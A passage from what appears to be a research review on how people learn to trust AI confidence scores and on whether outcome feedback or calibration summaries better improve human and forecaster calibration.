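The confidence scores in this experiment were far more informative than those of most real systems. A participant who accepted every answer the overconfident AI gave at 80% confidence or above, and rejected the rest, would have been right about 97% of the time, as good as the ideal observer. Participants could find that cut-off without knowing what any particular score means. With the two-level AI in the running example, no cut-off does better than 70%.

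Participants also never stated a probability, only answered "correct" or "wrong". The model assumes that someone who puts the AI's chance of being correct at 80% will answer "correct" 80% of the time, but that person would earn more by answering "correct" every time. If participants did so, the model would overstate how extreme their beliefs were. The readings in the table therefore combine what people believed with how consistently they acted on it.

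The model predicted 75% of individual choices, well above the 50% expected by chance. But Li and Steyvers don't report comparing it with other models, such as one in which people keep counts or one in which they search for a cut-off. They note that the experiment was a single session of 50 cases, that feedback was always immediate, and that participants had no way to check the AI's answers themselves. No group received a summary, so the experiment didn't test whether a calibration table would have taught people more, or sooner.

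### When confident errors come in a run

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on what happens when an AI's confidence is reliable, becomes unreliable for a while, and then recovers. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI to questions that were invented so that nobody could already know the answers. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and immediately learned whether they were correct.

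The confidence scores were informative throughout for the control group. Accepting every answer with confidence of 45% or above would have given 91% accuracy, and the group averaged 89%, so again people learned a clear signal almost perfectly. A second group saw ten cases with informative scores, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more cases like the first ten. Its average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and its accuracy was 78%. After the five errors, it earned about 4.0 cents per case, compared with 5.2 for the control group. Five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40% had a smaller effect on bets but reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents per case.

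Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. One error had no statistically clear effect on bets. After nine errors, participants were 72% accurate up to the 40th case and 84% accurate from then on, compared with 92% for a control group that saw none. Their average bet barely rose, from 5.6 cents in the earlier period to 5.8 in the later one, when the control group was betting 6.8. People seem to have relearned how to use the scores faster than they became willing to bet on them again.

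This doesn't fit a learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.2, because the errors would keep only about 1% of their weight after 20 more cases. It could still be reasonable, since someone who has seen an AI go badly wrong several times in a row has reason to expect another bad run, and the participants couldn't know that none was coming.

### Users who can judge the case themselves

Most real users have their own opinion about whether the AI is right. That opinion gives them more evidence, but they may also trust it over the AI's confidence.

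Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 46 people judge the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. Participants marked a direction and stated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence, gave a final answer, and then saw the true direction. Each person worked with seven advisers, for 54 cases with each. Two advisers were designed to be as accurate as the participant but to state confidence 20 points higher or lower on average.

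A person who recalibrated fully would correct for that difference in average confidence, since it has nothing to do with accuracy. Participants partly corrected for it, but much less than a Bayesian model with the same information did. As a result, advisers with higher average confidence had more influence even when they were no more accurate. Participants also gave too much weight to their own answers. The advisers as a group were about as accurate as the participants, which would justify moving roughly halfway toward the adviser's answer, but participants moved only 36% of the way on average.

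Part of the problem was that participants had trouble noticing how the advisers differed. After each block, they could estimate the adviser's accuracy and confidence reasonably well, but their estimates did not reliably distinguish an adviser whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy from one whose confidence was unrelated to it. Discrimination is harder to see in a stream of outcomes than accuracy is, because people have to compare how confident the adviser was when it was right with how confident it was when it was wrong. Longer blocks might not have helped much, since participants' behaviour had largely settled after the first third of each block.

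In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues described each adviser's accuracy and confidence to 43 other people in advance, then gave them the same feedback after each case. Overall, their use of advice was not significantly closer to optimal than the first group's. People were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, but the similar results suggest that much of the difficulty lay in applying what they knew about the advisers to each case.

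Users may simply carry a single impression of the AI from case to case. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed conditions from lists of symptoms. Each participant made 30 decisions with advice from a simulated AI that stated its confidence. After each decision, they saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The rating strongly predicted whether they would switch to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

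In Li and Steyvers's terms, these users were relying heavily on baseline trust. The correlations, between 0.80 and 0.95, look stronger than they would for individual decisions because Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged the decisions at each level of trust. Trust was also hard to predict from the AI's record. A running average of outcomes, calculated like the fixed-rate learner's estimate, correlated at only 0.43 with the trust that new participants reported. Weighting each outcome by the AI's stated confidence should have improved the prediction if people had been paying close attention to confident errors, but it did not.

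Users may also adopt an AI's level of confidence without learning what it means. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested 300 novices who were learning to judge whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They first made 100 judgments and saw the true answer after each, then practised with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked without answers or predictions. One group saw confidence scores that were much too cautious given the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated scores, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. Only the group that saw the cautious scores became better calibrated, largely by giving less extreme probabilities. The cautious scores suited novices who were right about 70% of the time and far too sure of themselves. Calibrating their own judgments is a different skill from recalibrating the AI's scores.

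### Confidence from human advisers

Psychologists studied this problem with human advisers before they studied it with AI. The advisers in these experiments are usually simulated, but participants see a face, hear a voice or believe that another person is answering.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people need to see outcomes to learn what an adviser's confidence means. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard an adviser say either "I'm sure" or "I think", and then gave a final answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Each of the four advisers gave advice 100 times. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when sure, and the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy.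 Pescetelli and Yeung call the first kind "calibrated", but the two kinds actually differ in discrimination.

Participants put more trust in advisers who were more accurate and in those whose confidence was informative, and these advisers influenced their answers more. Feedback made no reliable difference to these effects. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback, but people without it clearly learned something about the advisers.

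People could judge an adviser's accuracy by comparing the advice with their own judgment. A participant who is right 71% of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time in 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20, or about 63%, of cases. With an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the figure is 54%. The 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a difference of about 8 points in agreement, which people could still notice. They can judge the adviser better by taking their own confidence into account. If a participant is 80% sure and the adviser disagrees, the adviser has only a 20% chance of being right, whereas disagreement on a case where the participant was guessing reveals very little about the adviser's accuracy.

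This substitute for feedback fails when the user and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, because the user counts shared errors as evidence that the adviser is reliable. It also works only if the user knows something about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied repeated conversations with advisers and found that people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice only when they got explicit feedback on the right answers.

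Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, ran a stricter test of recalibration, which most people failed. Sixty participants watched two advisers, supposedly fellow participants, try to pick which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Over 120 cases, they saw each adviser's answer and confidence on a sliding scale, and then the correct answer. Every 30 cases, they also saw each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence. They then made 60 bets without seeing the pictures, relying only on the same two advisers, who now always disagreed.

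In the main comparisons, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was under- or overconfident by a roughly constant amount. The best strategy was to correct for a difference of about 15 points. For instance, participants should have followed the underconfident adviser even when it was up to 15 points less confident than the calibrated one. Instead, they tended to follow the calibrated adviser, even when it was up to about 4 points less confident. When choosing between an overconfident and a calibrated adviser, participants took the scores at face value on average, though individuals varied a lot.

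Inattention can't explain why participants didn't adjust for how confident an adviser usually was, because they did adjust for how often an adviser was right. When two advisers were equally confident on average but one was more accurate, participants preferred the more accurate one even when that adviser was about 13 points less confident in a given case, close to the ideal 15. The summaries contained both averages needed to correct for an adviser's usual confidence.

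Several differences could explain why Li and Steyvers's participants did so much better. They made a decision in every case and found out immediately whether it had paid off, while Stanciu and Fiser's participants spent the learning phase watching. They had one source to learn about instead of two, and they saw confidence as a number instead of a position on a scale. The feedback also made the AI's bias much clearer. In the dot experiment, someone who kept taking the overconfident AI's "60%" at face value would have been wrong, and lost a cent, nearly every time. A constant bias of 15 points doesn't cause such a run of obvious failures, and most bets come out the same whether or not a person corrects for it.

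## When do single outcomes fail to change beliefs about an AI?

Li and Steyvers's participants learned to use an AI's scores within 50 cases, but they saw every outcome immediately. People learn much less about an AI when they never find out whether it was right. Even when they find out after every answer, many keep reporting exactly the same belief about it.

### When users never see the right answer

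In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rate their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and answered again after each conversation.

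The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the student's original answer, and the main measure was how often students switched to its answer. The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for about half of them, and dropped the assistant that was right half the time. The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth round:

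| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers relied much more on the assistant with the good record. Among students who didn't see the answers, the difference in reliance (38% versus 48%) could easily be chance.

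The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because the fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), whereas in the other two experiments it was one they were very unsure about. Every student who switched in Experiment 3 therefore gave up a correct answer. Those who had seen the assistant get four out of four switched more often (67%) than those who had not seen the answers (38%). They were right to trust the assistant more after seeing its record, but the record only showed how often it had been right, and the assistant gave no confidence score that might have marked its fifth answer as doubtful.

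Bad records had less effect than one might expect. In Experiment 1, 61% of students followed an assistant they had just seen fail all four times, while about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The same group rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Someone who is guessing may find it hard to ignore a fluent argument, even from a source they distrust.

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could judge an adviser by comparing its advice with their own opinion. Students here learned so little without the answers because the design removed that clue. The first four questions were two that the student had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. An assistant that is always right agrees with the student on the first pair and disagrees on the second, and one that is always wrong does the reverse. With either assistant, the student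 sees two agreements and two disagreements, all on questions they feel sure about. Real conversations wouldn't be so evenly balanced, but students' confidence would still have been a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Students could partly tell from the arguments whether the assistant was right. In the Experiment 3 conversations without correct answers, when the assistant disagreed with students in the first four rounds, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet students who had resisted false arguments did not become more sceptical of the assistant in the fifth round. There was a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in Experiment 2, where students rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for the always-wrong one) but ended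 up following the two equally often.

These experiments bear only partly on confidence scores. The assistant never stated a numerical confidence, so students could learn how much to trust it overall but not what "90%" means. They each had five conversations, with only four outcomes before the one that counted, and no money depended on their accuracy. The records in Experiment 3 were also as extreme as possible. It is much harder to notice that an AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, so users of such an AI would probably need outcomes even more.

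*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found no learning over time, on average, among people who had an AI's advice on whether someone was over or under 21 but were never told the correct answer. It had no comparison group that received feedback, so it is weaker evidence than Experiment 3 that the missing outcomes explain the lack of learning.

### When reported beliefs stay flat

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They then reported, from 0 to 100,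 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The AI displayed no confidence scores, so this experiment too is about learning overall accuracy.

To compare these reports with the Beta-Bernoulli update, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their starting belief. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. If someone starts at p with the weight of n cases, the two answers should be

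(pn + 1)/(n + 1) and pn/(n + 1)

If a participant's initial belief about the AI's accuracy has the weight of n cases, the gap between their estimate after a right answer and their estimate after a wrong one is 1/(n + 1). For example, a participant who starts at 70% and would move to 73% after a right answer or 63% after a wrong one has a gap of 10 points, so their initial belief has the weight of nine cases.

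Biswas and colleagues then measured the updating slope, which is 1 if reports move as much as the ideal learner's belief and 0 if they don't move at all. The slope was about 0.5, so when the ideal learner would lower the estimate by 8 points, the average report fell by about 4. Some participants answered the hypothetical questions inconsistently, but the slope stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 under every rule the researchers tried for handling those answers. Since the benchmark depends on what participants predicted about themselves, this means they moved about half as far as their own predictions implied. Some of the shortfall could come from participants overestimating how strongly they would react.

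The average also hides a lot. In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers went back to the 7,200 reports and found that 67.3% were identical to the one before. Another 9.1% had changed by less than five points. The slope depended heavily on whether the unchanged reports were included:

| Reports included | Updating slope |
|---|---|
| All | 0.494 |
| Excluding sequences that a "no change" model fitted best | 0.682 |
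| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 |

People may learn from an outcome without changing their reported belief, so flat reports don't necessarily mean that they ignore two outcomes in three and respond almost perfectly to the rest. Suppose the ideal user who started at 90% and reached 80% after ten outcomes rounds every report to the nearest ten. Starting with the initial belief, their reports would be 90, 90, 90, 80, 90, 90, 90, 80, 80, 80 and 80. Seven of the ten outcomes don't change the report, although this user learned everything there was to learn. Each right answer moved their actual belief by only about one point, which many people wouldn't bother to report.

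The same example shows why the slope of 0.949 is not evidence of nearly ideal learning. The three reports that changed moved by 10 points each, while the underlying belief moved by about 7, 1 and 5. Analyzing only the reports that changed exaggerates how much the belief moved, so *The Belief Update Gate* treats the slope as a description of the data, not as a learning rate.

Rounding probably doesn't explain every unchanged report. Some participants never changed their report within any task. Their reports stayed an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1 by the end of a task. Rounding can't account for an error as large as 29.5 points. The participants who never changed their report had also seen outcomes that were just as surprising, on average. They may have ignored the evidence, or they may have learned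 from it and not bothered to move the slider, and the data can't distinguish the two.

According to the reanalysis, users did change their reports more often after surprising outcomes. For a user who put the AI's chance of being right at 90%, the odds of a change were roughly three times as high after an error as after a right answer. When users changed a report, they moved it about 0.19 of the way from their old belief to the outcome, close to the learning rate of 0.2 used earlier to illustrate a fixed-rate learner. Changes were also somewhat more common in the first three trials of a task (36–37% of reports) than later (about 29–33%). This is partly what an ideal learner would do, since each new outcome counts for less as evidence builds up, but fatigue would produce much the same pattern.

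Beliefs also carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy at grammar reveals little about its accuracy with pictures. Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. Once the researchers controlled for this reported belief, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference to the starting belief in the next. The reports also matched behavior, as participants let the AI answer more often when they reported a higher belief in it.

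Both papers suggest summaries as a possible remedy. The paper on the original experiment proposes displaying a running record, such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session", and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary cumulative summaries of performance. A running count could help if people dismiss each outcome as too small to act on, because it would show them the total. But neither paper tested this, and a summary would help less if someone had already updated their belief but left the slider alone.

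### Does seeing outcomes improve decisions?

Most studies of people working with AI don't let participants learn from outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback in any condition, and none varied whether participants received it. A typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice.

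The measure of success is Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations between joint performance and the better party's performance alone. A positive value means that working together helped.

| Conditions | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

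The differences don't exactly match the other columns because Berger and colleagues estimated each one separately, from the full range of plausible values. The overall difference favours feedback, but its interval just includes zero, and the evidence for it is weak.

Feedback made a clearer difference when the AI explained its answers, and there was no sign that it mattered without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and a user who never sees outcomes has little chance to discover the error. However, only 24 of the results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

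These comparisons are correlational, because they compare different studies. The studies with feedback covered tasks such as predicting reoffending, screening baggage X-rays and picking the winners of basketball games. They may have differed from the other studies in how hard the tasks were or how much better the AI was than the participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other characteristic from the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the effects never changed. Those characteristics are therefore less likely to explain the effects, but characteristics that nobody recorded still could. The effect of feedback could also be larger than it looks, since most studies averaged performance over all trials, including early ones in which participants had seen few outcomes.

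These studies also provide almost no evidence about summary feedback. Of the 98 results with feedback, 94 came from conditions that gave it on every trial and only four from conditions that gave it every 30 trials.

Two earlier experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, did vary outcome feedback (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*). Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would go on a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate, also a percentage, and could revise their own. Half the groups were told after each couple whether the second date had happened. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and ten couples counted towards the results.

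The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

weight = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate)

A person who starts at 40% and sees the AI's 70% gives the AI a weight of 0.5 by moving to 55%, or a weight of 1 by moving to 70%. Feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced participants' errors by about half that amount in the first experiment and had no statistically clear effect on them in the second.

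The gain may have been small partly because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's (for instance, from 40% to 85% when the AI said 70%) rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Participants with feedback also gave the AI less weight immediately after following it had made their estimate worse. Because the AI was better than they were on average, reacting to individual failures tended to make them less accurate. Some of Ahn's participants seem to have reacted too much to outcomes, while Biswas's often showed no reaction.

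Ahn and colleagues treat going past the AI's estimate as a form of overtrust, but their regression implies that accuracy kept improving up to a weight of about 2. This is partly because their main measure was the absolute gap between the estimate and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, an estimate of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while an estimate of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30. Going past the AI's estimate would also be sensible if its percentages were too cautious. The experiments show that outcomes changed how much people relied on the AI's percentages, but not whether people learned what the percentages meant.

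Ahn and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to see explanations or not. The explanations were bar charts of the factors behind the AI's predictions. Feedback worked about equally well with and without them, for both reliance and accuracy. This counts against the pattern Berger and colleagues found across studies, at least for explanations of this kind.

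## Did aggregate feedback teach forecasters to be calibrated?

Feedback summarizing their accuracy taught people to give better-calibrated probabilities, at least for the kind of question they had practised on. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. They answered general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people, by choosing one of two answers and stating the chance that they were right, from 50% to 100%. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

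The participants improved without finding out which answers were right. A follow-up paper, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), mentions that nobody had told the people in the 11-session version the correct answer to any question. They might learn that only 75% of their "90%" answers were right, but not which ones were wrong. The experiment is therefore a rare test of aggregate feedback alone, although it doesn't show whether feedback on single outcomes would have worked better or worse.

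Practice probably doesn't explain the early jump. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people three successive sets of ten similar questions without feedback and found that calibration was no better on the third set than on the first. But 30 questions are far fewer than the 200 that the trainees answered before their first summary.

### How much the trainees improved

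These studies measure calibration with the calibration penalty from the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were correct, weighted by the number of answers at each probability level. Koriat and colleagues report that training improved the average score of 12 people from 0.015 to 0.005 and cut their overconfidence from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. The square roots of those scores give a typical gap of about 12 points before training and 7 after.

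Most of those remaining 7 points could be chance. If a perfectly calibrated person gives n answers at probability p, the share right will still miss p by a squared gap of p(1 − p)/n on average. Weighting each level by its share of all N answers, n/N, cancels the n, so the expected score is

Σ p(1 − p)/N

For someone who uses 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% over 200 answers, this is 0.95/200, or about 0.0048. The trainees' score of 0.005 was therefore about as good as a score from 200 answers is likely to get. The later sessions added so little partly because hardly any measurable error remained after the first summary.

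### Why one summary was nearly enough

To state a probability, a person first has to form a feeling of certainty and then turn it into a number. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned to make a simple adjustment in the second step. They cite typical results from untrained people, who are right about 60% of the time when they say 70% and about 75% of the time when they say 90%. Someone who sees this in a summary can change the numbers and leave everything else alone:

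| Feeling | Number before feedback | Share right | Number after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Very sure | 90% | 75% | 75% |

If half of this person's answers fall in each row, the calibration penalty is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.15² ≈ 0.016, close to the trainees' starting score. Using the new numbers immediately reduces it to zero. Discrimination doesn't change, because the person knows no more about cities and is no better at telling which answers are likely to be wrong. Those abilities would presumably improve gradually with practice, whereas a person can use a new number as soon as they know what it should be.

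A summary of 200 answers is also large enough to make the most serious errors obvious. Untrained people in the follow-up claimed to be certain of 22.4% of their answers, and 15% of those answers were wrong. At that rate, the first summary would include about 45 answers at 100% confidence, of which about seven were wrong. Answers given with certainty should never be wrong, so one summary is enough to show the problem. Finer corrections are harder because there are fewer answers at each confidence level. If the answers were spread evenly over six levels, each level would have about 33, and the share of correct answers at 70% confidence would have a standard error of 8 points. Much of the change from one session's summary to the next would be noise.

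Koriat and colleagues doubt that poor calibration is fully explained by people's errors in translating their confidence into numbers. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. If the trainees had only learned to use the probability scale better, one might expect them to improve on every task that used it.

Their own experiment also reduced overconfidence without any feedback. When 68 people had to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing, their combined calibration score improved from 0.022 to 0.005, and their overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. In a second experiment, writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, but writing one reason for it did not. Some overconfidence therefore seems to arise before people choose a number, because they neglect evidence against their answer. This doesn't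 mean that the trainees had learned to weigh evidence better, since a summary can correct a number that is too high whatever the cause.

### What lasted, and what training didn't change

The follow-up tested 15 of the trainees three months to a year after their training. It also tested 12 untrained people and eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions. The last column of the table divides the rise in people's confidence from hard questions to easy ones by the rise in the share they got right, so the ideal value is 1.

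| Group | Share right | Confidence minus share right | Calibration score | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The trained group was significantly better calibrated than the experts or the untrained group, which suggests that the benefit lasted. But the comparison wasn't randomized. Only 16 of the original 24 trainees agreed to return, and the researchers asked only the trained group and the experts to be as well calibrated as possible.

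Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also point out that the trainees may have been lucky with the test. They got about 67% right in the last round of training and 67% on the test, so confidence levels that suited the training questions would suit the test questions too. Training had not made them more sensitive to difficulty. Across all participants, people got 81% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones right. With a sensitivity of 0.30, average confidence would rise by only about 7 points from hard questions to easy ones. Someone with that sensitivity can be well calibrated overall while being overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

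That could explain the limited transfer even if people learned a simple adjustment. The person in the example learned to say 75% instead of 90% because the answers they felt very sure of were right 75% of the time on the training questions. On an easier quiz, answers they felt equally sure of might be right 90% of the time, so 75% would be too low.

All eight experts were underconfident, and as a group they were no better calibrated than the untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts had overcorrected, which can happen when people know the direction of a bias but not its size. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the research project that included the follow-up, adds that lengthy instructions about calibration had no effect on another group, and that just warning people about overconfidence doesn't reduce it. A summary of a person's own answers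 shows how large a correction that person needs. Some people need none, since about a third of the participants in the training experiments already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before they began.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

The trainees answered questions about settled facts, not forecasting questions. Onkal and Muradoglu note that researchers disagree about whether results from such factual questions apply to forecasts. *The Psychology of Confidence* describes three experiments in which people predicted events in the coming month, such as election results and sports matches. Their confidence followed almost the same pattern as other people's confidence on factual questions of similar difficulty, which is some reason to expect that similar training would work for forecasters.

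Professional weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration outside the laboratory. The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain and snow nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In 1977, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* reported that US forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Experienced bridge players are another example. They find out within minutes whether they won the number of tricks they bid.

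Both groups get prompt, clear outcomes, but that may not be why they are well calibrated. They also have years of practice at one kind of judgment, and people who are bad at it may quit. Weather forecasters may also get a good starting number from the National Weather Service's statistical probability forecasts. In a 1981 update of their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether forecasters performed well on quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature because of training, experience, special instructions or the quantities themselves.

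Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a consistent reasoner who knows the outcomes of all previous events when making each judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without outcomes, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent. A person who overestimates the size of European cities, for example, will repeat the mistake across questions and won't discover it without seeing outcomes. This theoretical result doesn't show that real people learn from outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein also suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

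Two studies of weather forecasters looked at feedback more directly. According to Onkal and Muradoglu, Murphy and Daan (1984) and Murphy and colleagues (1985) both found calibration feedback effective in the field. Murphy (1985) describes the first study in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*. It compared the first and second years of a forecasting experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. By the second year, the forecasters had received feedback but also had another year of experience, so comparing the two years cannot separate the effects.

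The 1980 trainees became better calibrated without seeing any outcomes, so people don't need trial-by-trial feedback to improve. They may not need calibration tables either, if experienced bridge players became well calibrated just by playing. Neither case shows which kind of feedback works faster for the same people on the same task.

### Recent training courses

Companies now sell calibration training that combines feedback with other techniques. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested an online course with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests, after which trainees see the correct answers and a comparison of their actual and expected performance. It also teaches them to imagine their answer is wrong and explain why, and to compare a bet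 on their answer with a bet on a wheel that wins with the probability they stated.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. They judged 20 statements true or false, rating their confidence from 50% to 100%, and for 20 cities they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the population. At first they were overconfident about the ranges, which contained the true figure much less than 90% of the time, and underconfident about the true-or-false judgments. The course substantially reduced the overconfidence but made the underconfidence worse.

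Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure was this low because opposite biases on the two tasks cancelled out. Underconfidence on the true-or-false questions averaged 12 points over the two tests and was worse on the second. For the combined figure to be 1 point, the analysts must still have been overconfident about the ranges by roughly 14 points or more.

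Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at judging how confident to be. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The course may have lowered confidence partly because it covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence. If analysts had responded only to their own results, the underconfident ones should have become more confident. But the practice questions covered many subjects, and some analysts who were underconfident about cities may have been overconfident on the practice questions.

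The study had no untrained comparison group, so the changes could have had causes other than the training, although Kelly and Mandel matched the two sets of questions using data from an earlier experiment. The course also combined answers, summaries and advice, so we can't tell from its results what effect the summaries had on their own.

A much shorter course modestly improved real forecasts. In Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice's *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2024), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training with the more challenging version of the app reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was not specific to football, so this result is more encouraging about transfer than those of the 1980 experiments.

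Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared people who were similar on recorded characteristics, but those people may still have differed in ways nobody recorded. They describe the results as only a proof of concept and call for further work on how the app produces its effect.

### When calibration feedback failed

Feedback on accuracy hasn't always improved calibration. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which it did, but also two exceptions, Sharp and colleagues (1988) and Doussau and colleagues (2023). In the 1988 study, feedback instead improved resolution, which people can't do by simply shifting all their confidence ratings up or down. This suggests that some people use feedback to work out which of their judgments to trust, even if their average confidence stays wrong.

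Onkal and Muradoglu list several studies from 1958 onwards in which feedback improved calibration, mostly on general-knowledge questions. But in their 1981 update, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that training can improve calibration only to a limited extent. The failures to transfer and the analysts' growing underconfidence also suggest that a correction can do harm when the questions change.

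Onkal and Muradoglu describe three studies that gave forecasters a single overall accuracy score. Staël von Holstein (1972) and Fischer (1982) found that the score had no effect, while Kidd (1973) found that it could help. Such feedback may fail because a forecaster who learns only that their Brier score was 0.25 can't tell whether they were too confident, too cautious or facing hard questions.

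## Which worked better for forecasters, outcomes or summaries?

Summaries worked better than outcomes in the two main experiments that compared them. The difference was much clearer when people forecast football games, where calibration summaries helped and plain outcomes did very little. When students forecast share prices, every group became better calibrated, but only the group with summaries improved significantly in overall accuracy. In both experiments, forecasters received outcomes in batches between sessions, so neither tested feedback given right after each judgment.

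### Forecasting football games

Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. The feedback was either only the outcomes or performance feedback on calibration, resolution, or covariance, which comes from another way of breaking down the Brier score.

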